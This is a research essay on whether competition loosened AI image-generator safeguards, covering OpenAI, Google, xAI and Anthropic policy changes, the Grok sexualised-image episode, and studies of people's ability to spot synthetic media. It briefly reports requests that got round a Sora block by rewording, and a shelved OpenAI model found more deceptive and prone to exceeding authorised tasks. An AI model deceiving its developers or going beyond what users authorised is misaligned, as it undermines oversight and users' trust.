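In March 2025, OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT. It accepted requests for pictures of public figures unless they had opted out. DALL-E 3 had rejected such requests.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, explained the change in a 2025 blog post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, and that OpenAI did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. She thought companies gave too little weight to what they lose by refusing. A ban on memes prevents some offensive ones, but also many harmless ones that nobody ever sees. She added that better technical controls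 had let OpenAI replace blanket refusals with narrower ones, and that it kept stronger protections for people under 18.

Jang expected some readers to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and thought this would be unfair to the team's research and debates. She did not mention a competitor. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that looser rivals such as xAI might have pressed OpenAI to keep pace. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the new rules. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as if San Francisco's values were being pushed on the whole world, and that the growing number of developers had ended this. Neither The Decoder nor Willison had inside information about the decision.

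The effect of complaints about refusals is hard to separate from the effect of competition. Jang gave the example of the older system refusing to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. A company without rivals could ignore users who found such refusals annoying, but by 2025 those users could switch to Grok.

The launch of the new image generator was a commercial success. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cited a claim that it led a million people to sign up to ChatGPT in one hour. OpenAI had already decided to loosen its rules by then, although it may have hoped for a similar response. The generator could also write legible text and make more realistic pictures, which probably attracted more people than the looser rules did.

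Politics may also have mattered. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Meta announced the same month that it would end its fact-checking programme in the US. Relaxing limits on speech had become safer for American companies, regardless of what their rivals did.

Whatever its cause, the change left people outside OpenAI to do work that the company had been doing for them. A politician had previously had some protection from ChatGPT even if she knew nothing about it. To keep that protection, she now had to find out about the opt-out list and fill in a form, and she would have to do the same for every other developer that adopted one.

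### Different rules at the same time

By October 2025 the major companies still had very different rules. The Tow Center at Columbia University's journalism school asked six image and video generators to show each of 15 public figures at a protest (Columbia Journalism Review, *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too*, 2025). Grok accepted all 15, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest until that month, when a new version began to make realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Musk and others.

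OpenAI's new video app, Sora 2, was the strictest of all. It made videos of real people only if they had uploaded their likeness and agreed to let others use it. OpenAI said the app was stricter than ChatGPT because "hyperrealistic video and audio" raised concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. Sora 2 also put a visible watermark on every video.

OpenAI further tightened Sora's restrictions soon after its launch, which competitive pressure does not easily explain. Meta was offering a similar app with fewer restrictions, and Sora gained a million downloads in five days, so OpenAI had strong reason to please its users. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that a request got round the block on depicting one president on 10 October, but the same request failed on 15 and 16 October.

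The block covered famous people but not invented events. Rubinson and Chomnalez deliberately left out claims about named officials, and Sora made videos for 16 of their 20 false claims. One video showed an election official in Moldova destroying ballots. OpenAI told them that such videos appeared to break its rules against misleading people and that it took action when it detected misuse.

Google placed fewer limits on its image generator, Nano Banana Pro. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested it in the weeks after its release in November. It illustrated all 30 of the false claims they gave it on the first attempt, including nine about public figures. Google asked to see the images but then did not comment.

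Google in late 2025 was clearly more permissive than OpenAI had been in 2024. In NewsGuard's tests, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 18 of its 20 prompts, while Google's Nano Banana Pro refused none of its 30. Refusals are a better measure than the share of requests that succeeded, because they don't depend on how good the pictures are. That share was 10 per cent for DALL-E 3 in 2024, and 80 per cent for Sora and 100 per cent for Nano Banana Pro in 2025. These figures are not a reliable measure of how steeply safeguards declined, because the tests used different claims and Sora's figure falls to 55 per cent without requests that succeeded only after rewording.

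OpenAI introduced its new rules seven months after Grok's image generator came out, and Google introduced its own seven months after that. The order is what one would expect if each company copied a looser rival, as players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. But the gaps are long for an industry that can release several models in that time, and no internal document has emerged showing that either company changed its rules because of a rival.

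CJR suggested another explanation, which is that politicians had begun to publish AI videos themselves. This makes it harder for a company to treat AI images of politicians as dangerous. Andrew Cuomo advertised his campaign for mayor of New York with AI-generated scenes of himself driving a subway train, while Trump and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, mocked their opponents with AI videos.

### The 2026 midterms

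Before the 2026 US midterm elections, OpenAI tightened its rules while two of its largest competitors loosened theirs. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would respond with cartoons to requests for pictures that showed election interference or might discourage people from voting. OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that someone would mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", while leaving room for satire.

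In 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six AI tools, and all of them produced convincing election fakes. It repeated its image-generation tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), written by one of the researchers, reported that ChatGPT now consistently responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI, however, made a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures, though *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that an invisible one remained.

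The other tools changed little. The title of the institute's account, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), overstates the results, since one company improved and two got worse.

A few days later, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) seemed to contradict the good news about OpenAI. It reported that, in a test, the company's new image generator had illustrated false claims about midterm candidates 80 per cent of the time.

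Both results can be right, because the cartoon rule covers pictures of election fraud and of obstacles to voting but not an embarrassing picture of a candidate, and OpenAI had allowed pictures of public figures since March 2025. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT Plus blocked every prompt about candidates but failed on 55 per cent of the prompts about voting. By late 2026 the weakness seems to have moved from voting to candidates, a change that a single score for a company's strictness would not show.

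The cartoon rule was also unreliable. Writing for Gizmodo, Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, got a plausible, realistic fake from ChatGPT on his first attempt, whereas it had refused a similar request from a CNET reporter. Gemini refused Pearl's request outright, although the Brennan Center had just found that Gemini had become more permissive. A single request is weak evidence about a tool that may respond differently the next time.

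OpenAI may have tightened its rules because of bad publicity, since the Brennan Center had published its first results in August. The approaching election was another obvious reason. Either way, competition did not stop it from adding a safeguard that made its product less useful to some customers.

But a rival can still make such a safeguard less effective. Ahmed described a case in which one company's tool left the incriminating detail out of a picture and another company's tool added it.

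The Brennan Center's tests also offer some evidence that cost affects safeguards. In the spring, a fast version of ChatGPT complied with a request that a slower version had refused. Many companies charge extra for slower versions, which do more computing before they answer. Competition between developers is unlikely to explain a difference between two versions of OpenAI's own product. The most likely explanations are that careful checking takes computing time or that nobody had tested both versions. OpenAI had closed the gap by October.

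### Safety policies that mention rivals

Besides image rules, safeguards include published policies in which frontier developers state which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them.

OpenAI rewrote its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It had previously tested models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion by restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating misuse, including covert influence operations.

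OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger must also be plausible, measurable, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify. A gradual loss of trust in evidence would have trouble meeting these criteria even if it were serious, because it is slow, hard to measure and possible without AI.

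Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI fakes, wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). An AI safety researcher from outside the company defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is vague and hard to test before release.

Goldman and Kahn also mention that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act had just made testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. Companies may have lobbied the drafters, but the drafters themselves weren't competing for customers, so the change makes it more plausible that OpenAI dropped persuasion partly because it is hard to test.

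The decision moved OpenAI's protection against propaganda from before a release to after it. Monitoring after a release can catch propaganda campaigns. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. But according to a researcher Ahmed quotes, legitimate outlets had already been publishing the stories.

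The new framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that competitive pressure, not safety, "really governs their decisions".

OpenAI may lower its requirements in response to a rival only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done, and only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", and share information to prove it.

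If every developer followed this clause, none could start a round of weakening safeguards, because each would have to keep its own stronger than the others'. A single developer that ignored it could still lead the rest to lower their safeguards towards its own level. The reasoning resembles OpenAI's in 2019, when it decided that withholding GPT-2 achieved less once other groups could build it.

The clause describes what OpenAI might do, so it isn't evidence that competition has already removed a safeguard. It also applies only to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the framework matters more for synthetic media, because the framework now has no persuasion requirement that pressure from a rival could lead OpenAI to lower.

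The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People familiar with the testing linked this to pressure to release models quickly. This is more direct evidence of the effect of competition, although it comes from anonymous sources. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, and the framework describes automated tests that OpenAI designed to keep up with more frequent releases, but these tests can't find dangers that nobody thought to test for.

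Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has most openly cited competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral promise to pause development of a model if it could not make that model safe enough. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. According to Time, the new policy still commits Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

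Kaplan's reason resembles the developers' argument for early release, and it is strong evidence that competition weakened a commitment. However, that commitment concerned catastrophic risks, and dropping it did not make Claude more likely to write propaganda.

### Grok's image editing

xAI was responsible for the largest known failure of an image safeguard. On 29 December 2025, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, it launched a feature that let people on X edit pictures with Grok. Many used it to make sexualised images of real women, and some to make such images of children.

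The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time. An OpenAI model classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65 per cent, as sexualised.

With a sample this large, chance could shift the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate depends far more on the definition of "sexualised". The New York Times (2026) counted only images of women and reached a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41 per cent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the 3 million estimate does not show who had consented, because the researchers did not examine the original photographs.

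The estimate of about 23,000 for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Staff at the centre checked these images themselves and reported them to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material.

Musk first blamed users, saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

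Regulators had begun to act before X announced either restriction. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group, lists what they did. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general followed on 14 January. By the end of the month, 35 attorneys general had written to xAI and the EU had opened a formal investigation, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*.

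The restrictions reduced the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing. In a sample collected by AI Forensics, that share fell from 53 per cent around the end of December to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. This is unusually direct evidence for the second step in the chain from rivalry to public confusion, that a safeguard can reduce the harmful synthetic media a tool produces. But AI Forensics found that Grok could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and that its website and app, which are separate from X, produced far more explicit material.

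It is less clear that competition caused the failure. No major rival had fewer limits than Grok, so xAI was not matching a looser competitor. It may have hoped to attract users by offering what others refused. Musk boasted during the scandal that people had made 5.5 billion images with Grok in 30 days. But he had promoted Grok as rebellious since 2023 and had cut back moderation at X after buying it, so he might have made the same choice without any rivals. OpenAI and Google did not respond by offering the same thing.

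The episode also provides little evidence about whether people can still know what is true. Only about 6 per cent of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed public figures, and about a third of those figures were politicians. A sexualised image can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

### Releases that companies held back

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld models that they could have sold.

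Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, so in April Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI estimated that month that Mythos Preview had been about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic could delay a public release with little risk of being overtaken, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts for a developer with a large lead.

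In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

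Companies under competitive pressure can evidently still delay a product, but these delays lasted only weeks or months and were over dangers that could hurt the developer. A business will not pay for a model that exceeds its instructions, and a developer whose model helps criminals attack a bank can expect lawsuits and new laws. A convincing fake of a candidate does its developer much less harm. This may be why OpenAI could shelve a flagship model for deceptive behaviour and, a month later, have an image generator that illustrated most of the false claims NewsGuard tested it with.

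### Grading the evidence

In the table, "strong" means a company named competitors as a reason for a change it had made. "Moderate" means insiders anonymously gave competitors as a reason, or a company said it could change its rules in future because of rivals. "Weak" means only the timing or the incentives are consistent with competitive pressure. "Contrary" means a company kept or added a safeguard despite rivals' looser safeguards or the disadvantages of delay.

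| Case | Evidence that competition weakened a safeguard | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's image generator launches with few limits, August 2024 | Weak: few limits were a selling point | Musk's views on moderation |
| OpenAI allows public figures, March 2025 | Weak: Grok was looser, but had been for seven months | Needless refusals, US politics |
| OpenAI stops testing for persuasion, April 2025 | Weak: critics suspected commercial motives | Persuasion is hard to test |
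| OpenAI's clause about rivals, April 2025 | Moderate: a future possibility, with conditions | None needed, since the clause names rivals |
| OpenAI shortens safety testing, reported April 2025 | Moderate: anonymous insiders blamed pressure to release | Automated tests |
| Sora 2 launches with strict rules on real people, September 2025 | Contrary | Video is more deceptive than pictures |
| Gemini allows public figures, October 2025 | Weak: it followed OpenAI by seven months | Politicians' own use of AI |
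| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Weak: xAI may have wanted more users | Musk's views on moderation |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause, February 2026 | Strong, but not about synthetic media | None as direct as its own explanation |
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contrary, but not about synthetic media | A large lead made waiting affordable |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Contrary, but not about synthetic media | The faults would have hurt its customers |
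| ChatGPT turns election-fraud images into cartoons, October 2026 | Contrary | Bad publicity and an approaching election |

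## Whether people can recognise synthetic images and text

By autumn 2026, anyone could make realistic fake election images with at least one popular image generator. Viewers who can tell that an image is synthetic are harder to deceive, and researchers have run dozens of experiments to measure how often people can tell.

### Hits and false alarms

In a typical experiment, participants label each item in a mixture as real or synthetic. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items they call synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items they call synthetic. Someone who calls everything synthetic scores 100 per cent on both without distinguishing real items from synthetic ones.

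Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards one answer. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed a Microsoft online game in which 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgments in August 2024. The synthetic images came from DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and other generators. Players were right 62 per cent of the time, but about 68 per cent of the images they saw were synthetic, so a player who clicked "AI" every time would have beaten the average. Players' accuracy was similar for both kinds of image. They recognised 63 per cent of the synthetic images and about 60 per cent of the real ones.

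Psychologists separate skill from bias with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If the hit rate and false alarm rate are equal, d′ is 0 and the viewer can't tell real from synthetic. A hit rate of 62 per cent and a false alarm rate of 38 per cent give a d′ of 0.6, while rates of 95 and 5 per cent give 3.3. A related measure, the criterion, shows which answer a viewer leans towards when unsure.

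### Faces and news stories before ChatGPT

In 2022, the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested people on 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a face generator released in 2020. Participants did barely better than chance, according to The Decoder's *People don't recognize deepfakes and trust them more*. Farid told Scientific American that participants also found the synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones. StyleGAN2 could produce portraits for fake profiles, but not images of invented events.

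Most early research on machine-written news measured whether readers found it credible, not whether they could tell that a machine wrote it. Readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's articles almost as credible as those of The New York Times, but a reader can suspect that an article is synthetic and still believe it.

### Images and videos from newer generators

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, nine real and nine generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants mistook 38 per cent of the synthetic videos for real ones and 37 per cent of the real videos for synthetic ones. People also make both mistakes with voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance, partly because they often took human recordings for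 artificial ones.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer generators on a more politically useful subject, a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people viewed historical, film and nature scenes.

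| Study | Generators | Synthetic items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, Stable Diffusion 3 and others (images) | 63% | about 60% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE (video) | 57% | 64% |
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney (video) | 62% | 63% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Grok Imagine 1.0, Wan 2.6 and three open-weight models (video) | 53% | 76% |

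*DF26*, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", misleadingly describes the 53 per cent of synthetic clips that students called fake as near chance. The students called 24 per cent of real clips fake, and would have called synthetic clips fake at the same rate if they could not tell the two apart. Comparing the two rates gives a d′ of about 0.8, slightly better than the 0.66 in Xue and colleagues' study. The students were more inclined to answer "real" when unsure, but they were no worse at telling the difference.

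The subtitle is accurate for one generator, though. Viewers recognised only 25 per cent of the clips that the open-weight model LTX 2.3 made by animating the first frame of a real video. That is almost exactly the false alarm rate, so these clips probably looked no different from real footage. At the other extreme, viewers recognised 77 per cent of the clips from Grok Imagine.

Images from newer generators aren't always harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on still faces. Participants were right 57 per cent of the time in the StyleGAN2 test, 78 per cent with faces from GPT-5's image generator and 89 per cent with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer systems tend to make skin too smooth and people too perfect. These flaws may not help people spot a determined forger's images, because the forger can ask for an amateurish snapshot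 and keep the best of 50 attempts.

Studies also disagree largely because they use different material. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately picked difficult Midjourney pictures, and 165 people got 54 per cent right. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* reported a test by Matthew Groh's team at Northwestern University in which more than 50,000 people correctly identified 76 per cent of AI-generated images and 74 per cent of real photographs. Groh thought people might do much better when they studied an image than when they scrolled past it.

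Two reviews have pooled the older evidence. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent, with a margin of error that just includes chance, 50 per cent. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still faces and found an average of 56.1 per cent, which was reliably above chance. Neither average describes the generators of late 2026, because research lags behind the technology. For example, *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,203 students on faces from StyleGAN2, which was by then about six years old.

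On this evidence, people are poor at recognising synthetic pictures and video, but not helpless, and there is no clear sign that they have got worse since Hinton's warning. *Seeing is not always believing* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported an accuracy of 61 per cent for still images, close to the 62 per cent that Xue and colleagues found for video more than two years later. But the materials differ too much for a proper comparison.

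### Text

Readers do worse with text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, most of them about writing. In one, 151 consumers correctly told genuine restaurant reviews from generated ones 53 per cent of the time. In another, 60 trainee teachers scored 49.9 per cent on school essays. Only two of 24 results on text were clearly above chance. In one of those, 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written short narratives 66 per cent of the time.

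The count of two results better than chance is probably too low. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged, so a study with few readers could hardly show that they beat chance, however well they did. For example, two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy course were right 97 and 99 per cent of the time, but their result is not one of the two. The review also doesn't sort results by language model, so it can't show whether text from the newest models is harder to recognise.

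Recognising synthetic text is also less useful than recognising a synthetic photograph. A synthetic photograph is poor evidence that the event it shows happened, but an article may be accurate or false whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### What suspicion costs

A success rate of 62 per cent sounds mildly useful, but its value depends on how common synthetic images are. Suppose a viewer is right 62 per cent of the time about both real and synthetic images, and that 5 per cent of the images she sees are synthetic, a figure chosen only for illustration. After 10,000 images, her verdicts look like this:

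| | She calls it fake | She calls it real |
|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic images | 310 | 190 |
| 9,500 real images | 3,610 | 5,890 |

Of the 3,920 images she has called fake, only 310, or about 8 per cent, are fake. Her false alarms far outnumber her correct detections because there are 19 real images for every synthetic one. She is more reliable when she calls an image real, and is right 97 per cent of the time, but she would be right 95 per cent of the time if she picked images at random and called them real.

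Now suppose she follows advice to be more suspicious and catches 80 per cent of the synthetic images. If she is no better than before at telling them from real ones (her d′ is still 0.6), her false alarm rate rises to about 59 per cent. She catches 90 more fakes but rejects about 2,000 more real images, or 22 for each extra fake.

Advice to be suspicious is more sensible where fakes are common or mistakes do serious harm. If half the investment adverts that show a celebrity are synthetic, 62 per cent of those she calls fake will be fake, and she loses little by ignoring a genuine one. With news photographs in general, she would do better to check the images she suspects than to disbelieve them, though she would still have 3,920 to check. Cuihua Shen, a communication researcher and one of Xue's co-authors, told UC Davis that making scepticism the default is inefficient because it puts the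 burden on individuals.

The viewer would have to cut her false alarm rate from 38 to about 3 per cent for even half of her "fake" verdicts to be correct, assuming she still caught as many fakes. Training would have to teach people to trust real pictures as well as to notice fake ones.

### Whether training helps

Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces*, gave some participants tips on spotting StyleGAN2 faces and found no significant benefit. A later review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, described results from such interventions as mixed. In Diel and colleagues' review, accuracy averaged 65 per cent in experiments with training or other help, about ten points above the overall average. The experiments had different participants, so training may not account for the whole gap.

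Guo and colleagues ran a more detailed test. About half the participants received general training on five generators, and the others learned only the faults of the generator they would be tested on. All of them watched a short video and then practised, with the answers explained.

The specific training raised accuracy on single faces in the GPT-5 test from 82 to 94 per cent. General training barely changed accuracy in that test, from 75.1 to 75.7 per cent, and lowered it in the Stable Diffusion test from 88 to 81 per cent, because people started to reject real photographs. In the base-rate example, rejecting real photographs is the more harmful kind of mistake.

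Five months later, 342 of the 524 participants took another test, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly. Half of the questions used images they had already seen, but they did about as well on new images. People who had found the training useful may have been more likely to return. The experiment also had no untrained group, so some of the original improvement may have come from practice.

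Training on the faults of a specific generator is harder to use outside a laboratory, because someone who sees a picture online seldom knows which generator might have made it. The training also goes out of date when the developer fixes those faults.

### Confidence is not skill

Opinion polls measure how well people think they can recognise fakes, not how well they actually do. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), only 3 per cent of British adults said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. The same share felt very confident about telling genuine political information from fake online. Some respondents may have underestimated their ability.

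Xue and colleagues compared participants' confidence before the test with their results. On average, participants expected to get 62 per cent right, and they did. But the least accurate quarter overestimated themselves, expecting 59 per cent and getting 45, while the most accurate quarter underestimated themselves, expecting 64 and getting 82. People who rated their own AI literacy highly performed better, but they overestimated themselves by more.

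People who were overconfident in their judgments about whether videos were real were also more willing to share those they believed were real. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people who share synthetic videos may be those least inclined to check them.

### When people know more than the picture shows

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay argue that who shares a video matters more than how good it looks, but nearly all these experiments hide the source. Participants also can't look for other reports of the event, as a viewer at home could. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their test left out this kind of context.

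The experiments also make fakes easier to spot than they are at home, because they warn participants to expect them. In a study of 21 women by Kober and colleagues, which Ramos includes, those who knew that their partner in a text conversation might be an AI were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had not been told. The study is tiny, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people miss synthetic material because they don't think to look for it. A suspicious person can also test a conversation partner by asking questions, which isn't possible with a photograph.

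Guo and colleagues showed people a real face beside a synthetic one and asked which was real. Accuracy in the GPT-5 test was 85 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for single faces. Signal detection theory predicts an improvement at least this large even if the comparison reveals nothing new, because people who know that exactly one of two pictures is fake have two chances to notice something.

Combining several people's judgments can help a little in recognising manipulated videos. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos. Combining them made the verdicts more stable, but did not correct the verdicts on manipulated videos that most people had missed. People commenting on the same convincing clip may therefore all be wrong about it.

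The sceptics' argument depends most on whether people can judge a source. Saucier and colleagues, whose study is also in Ramos's review, asked 565 Americans to decide whether social media accounts belonged to bots or humans, and the participants did no better than chance. This weakens the sceptics' argument when posts come from strangers, but it doesn't show that people would misjudge a newspaper they read every day or a neighbour whose account they have followed for years.

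## How much synthetic content people meet and how much of it is false

How suspicious people should be of what they see online depends on how much of it is synthetic. Published estimates range from under 1 per cent to 59 per cent, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Some researchers measure what people produce with AI, such as the share of new web articles that a language model wrote. Others measure what people see, and a few try to estimate how much of that is false and could do harm. Any of these quantities can rise without the others. A million generated articles mislead no one if nobody opens them, and a synthetic image of a corgi can reach ten million viewers without misleading them. One robocall with a cloned voice adds almost nothing to a country's synthetic audio, but it might still keep some people from voting.

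### What fact-checkers find

The British charity Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). By October 2026, Full Fact said AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked.

The jump from four to 27 is too big to be chance, but the later figure of "nearly a quarter" doesn't show a further rise. Full Fact published just over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month. In an average month, 27 would be more than 40 per cent of them. October 2025 may have been an unusual month, or the charity may have counted differently a year later. Full Fact warned at the time that it had not tried to quantify the trend "in any rigorous way".

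Fact checks are also a biased sample of what people see. Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, that seem to matter and that they can settle. They can often settle whether a video is synthetic more easily than whether a politician's statistic is fair. Fact-checkers who have learned to look for AI-generated content will suspect it more often. They also never see most of what people share in private groups.

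Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, classified 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. It found that 94 items gave a substantially false or misleading impression. Only 46 of the 112 had a real potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest, abuse, damage to health or losses to a scam, and the other 66 had little or none.

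So most of the items were probably harmless individually, even though the people who collected them were looking for misinformation. The 46 are cases of possible harm, because the researchers judged what each fake might lead to and did not trace its actual effects. The sample wasn't random, so it doesn't show that 41 per cent of all synthetic misinformation is dangerous.

Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's warning that people mislead others with genuine information more often than with fabricated information.

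### Misleading posts on X

Community Notes, the correction system on X, gives researchers a much larger sample. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, and a note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts on X with Community Notes rated helpful, from January 2023 to January 2025. According to the notes, about 7.3 per cent of the posts were AI-generated. A language model rated these posts as less believable and less harmful than other misleading posts. They were more often about entertainment and came from smaller accounts, but were more likely to go viral.

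*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses notes up to January 2026 and covers only pictures and video. It includes notes that never got enough support to appear.

| What the note objected to | Images (66,135 posts) | Videos (86,131 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine material with a misleading caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited material | 23.3% | 9.3% |
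| AI-generated material | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Cheap fakes were several times as common as AI-generated ones. The AI-generated share can't be compared directly with Drolsbach and colleagues' 7.3 per cent, which is about half as large, because their figure includes posts without any picture or video. Better evidence of growth comes from Chrysidis and colleagues' data, in which the monthly number of notes on AI-generated material rose steadily and jumped after the release of popular generators such as Sora 2.

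AI-generated posts also reached a disproportionately large audience. Among the most popular 1 per cent of posts each month, AI-generated images were on average 1.56 times as common as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times. Much of this attention was likes, whereas miscaptioned material drew more replies and reposts. The first note on an AI-generated video typically appeared after about 11 hours, two hours later than on a miscaptioned one, and a viral post may have reached most of its audience by then.

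These two datasets contain only posts that somebody thought were misleading. The percentages therefore measure how much of the misinformation on X is synthetic, but not how much of all content on X is synthetic or how often an ordinary user sees a fake.

### What appears in a feed

Researchers have to classify posts themselves to find out how common synthetic material is among all posts. For *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran automatic detectors on posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. The detectors flagged about 12.3 per cent of the images and 1.4 per cent of the texts as AI-generated.

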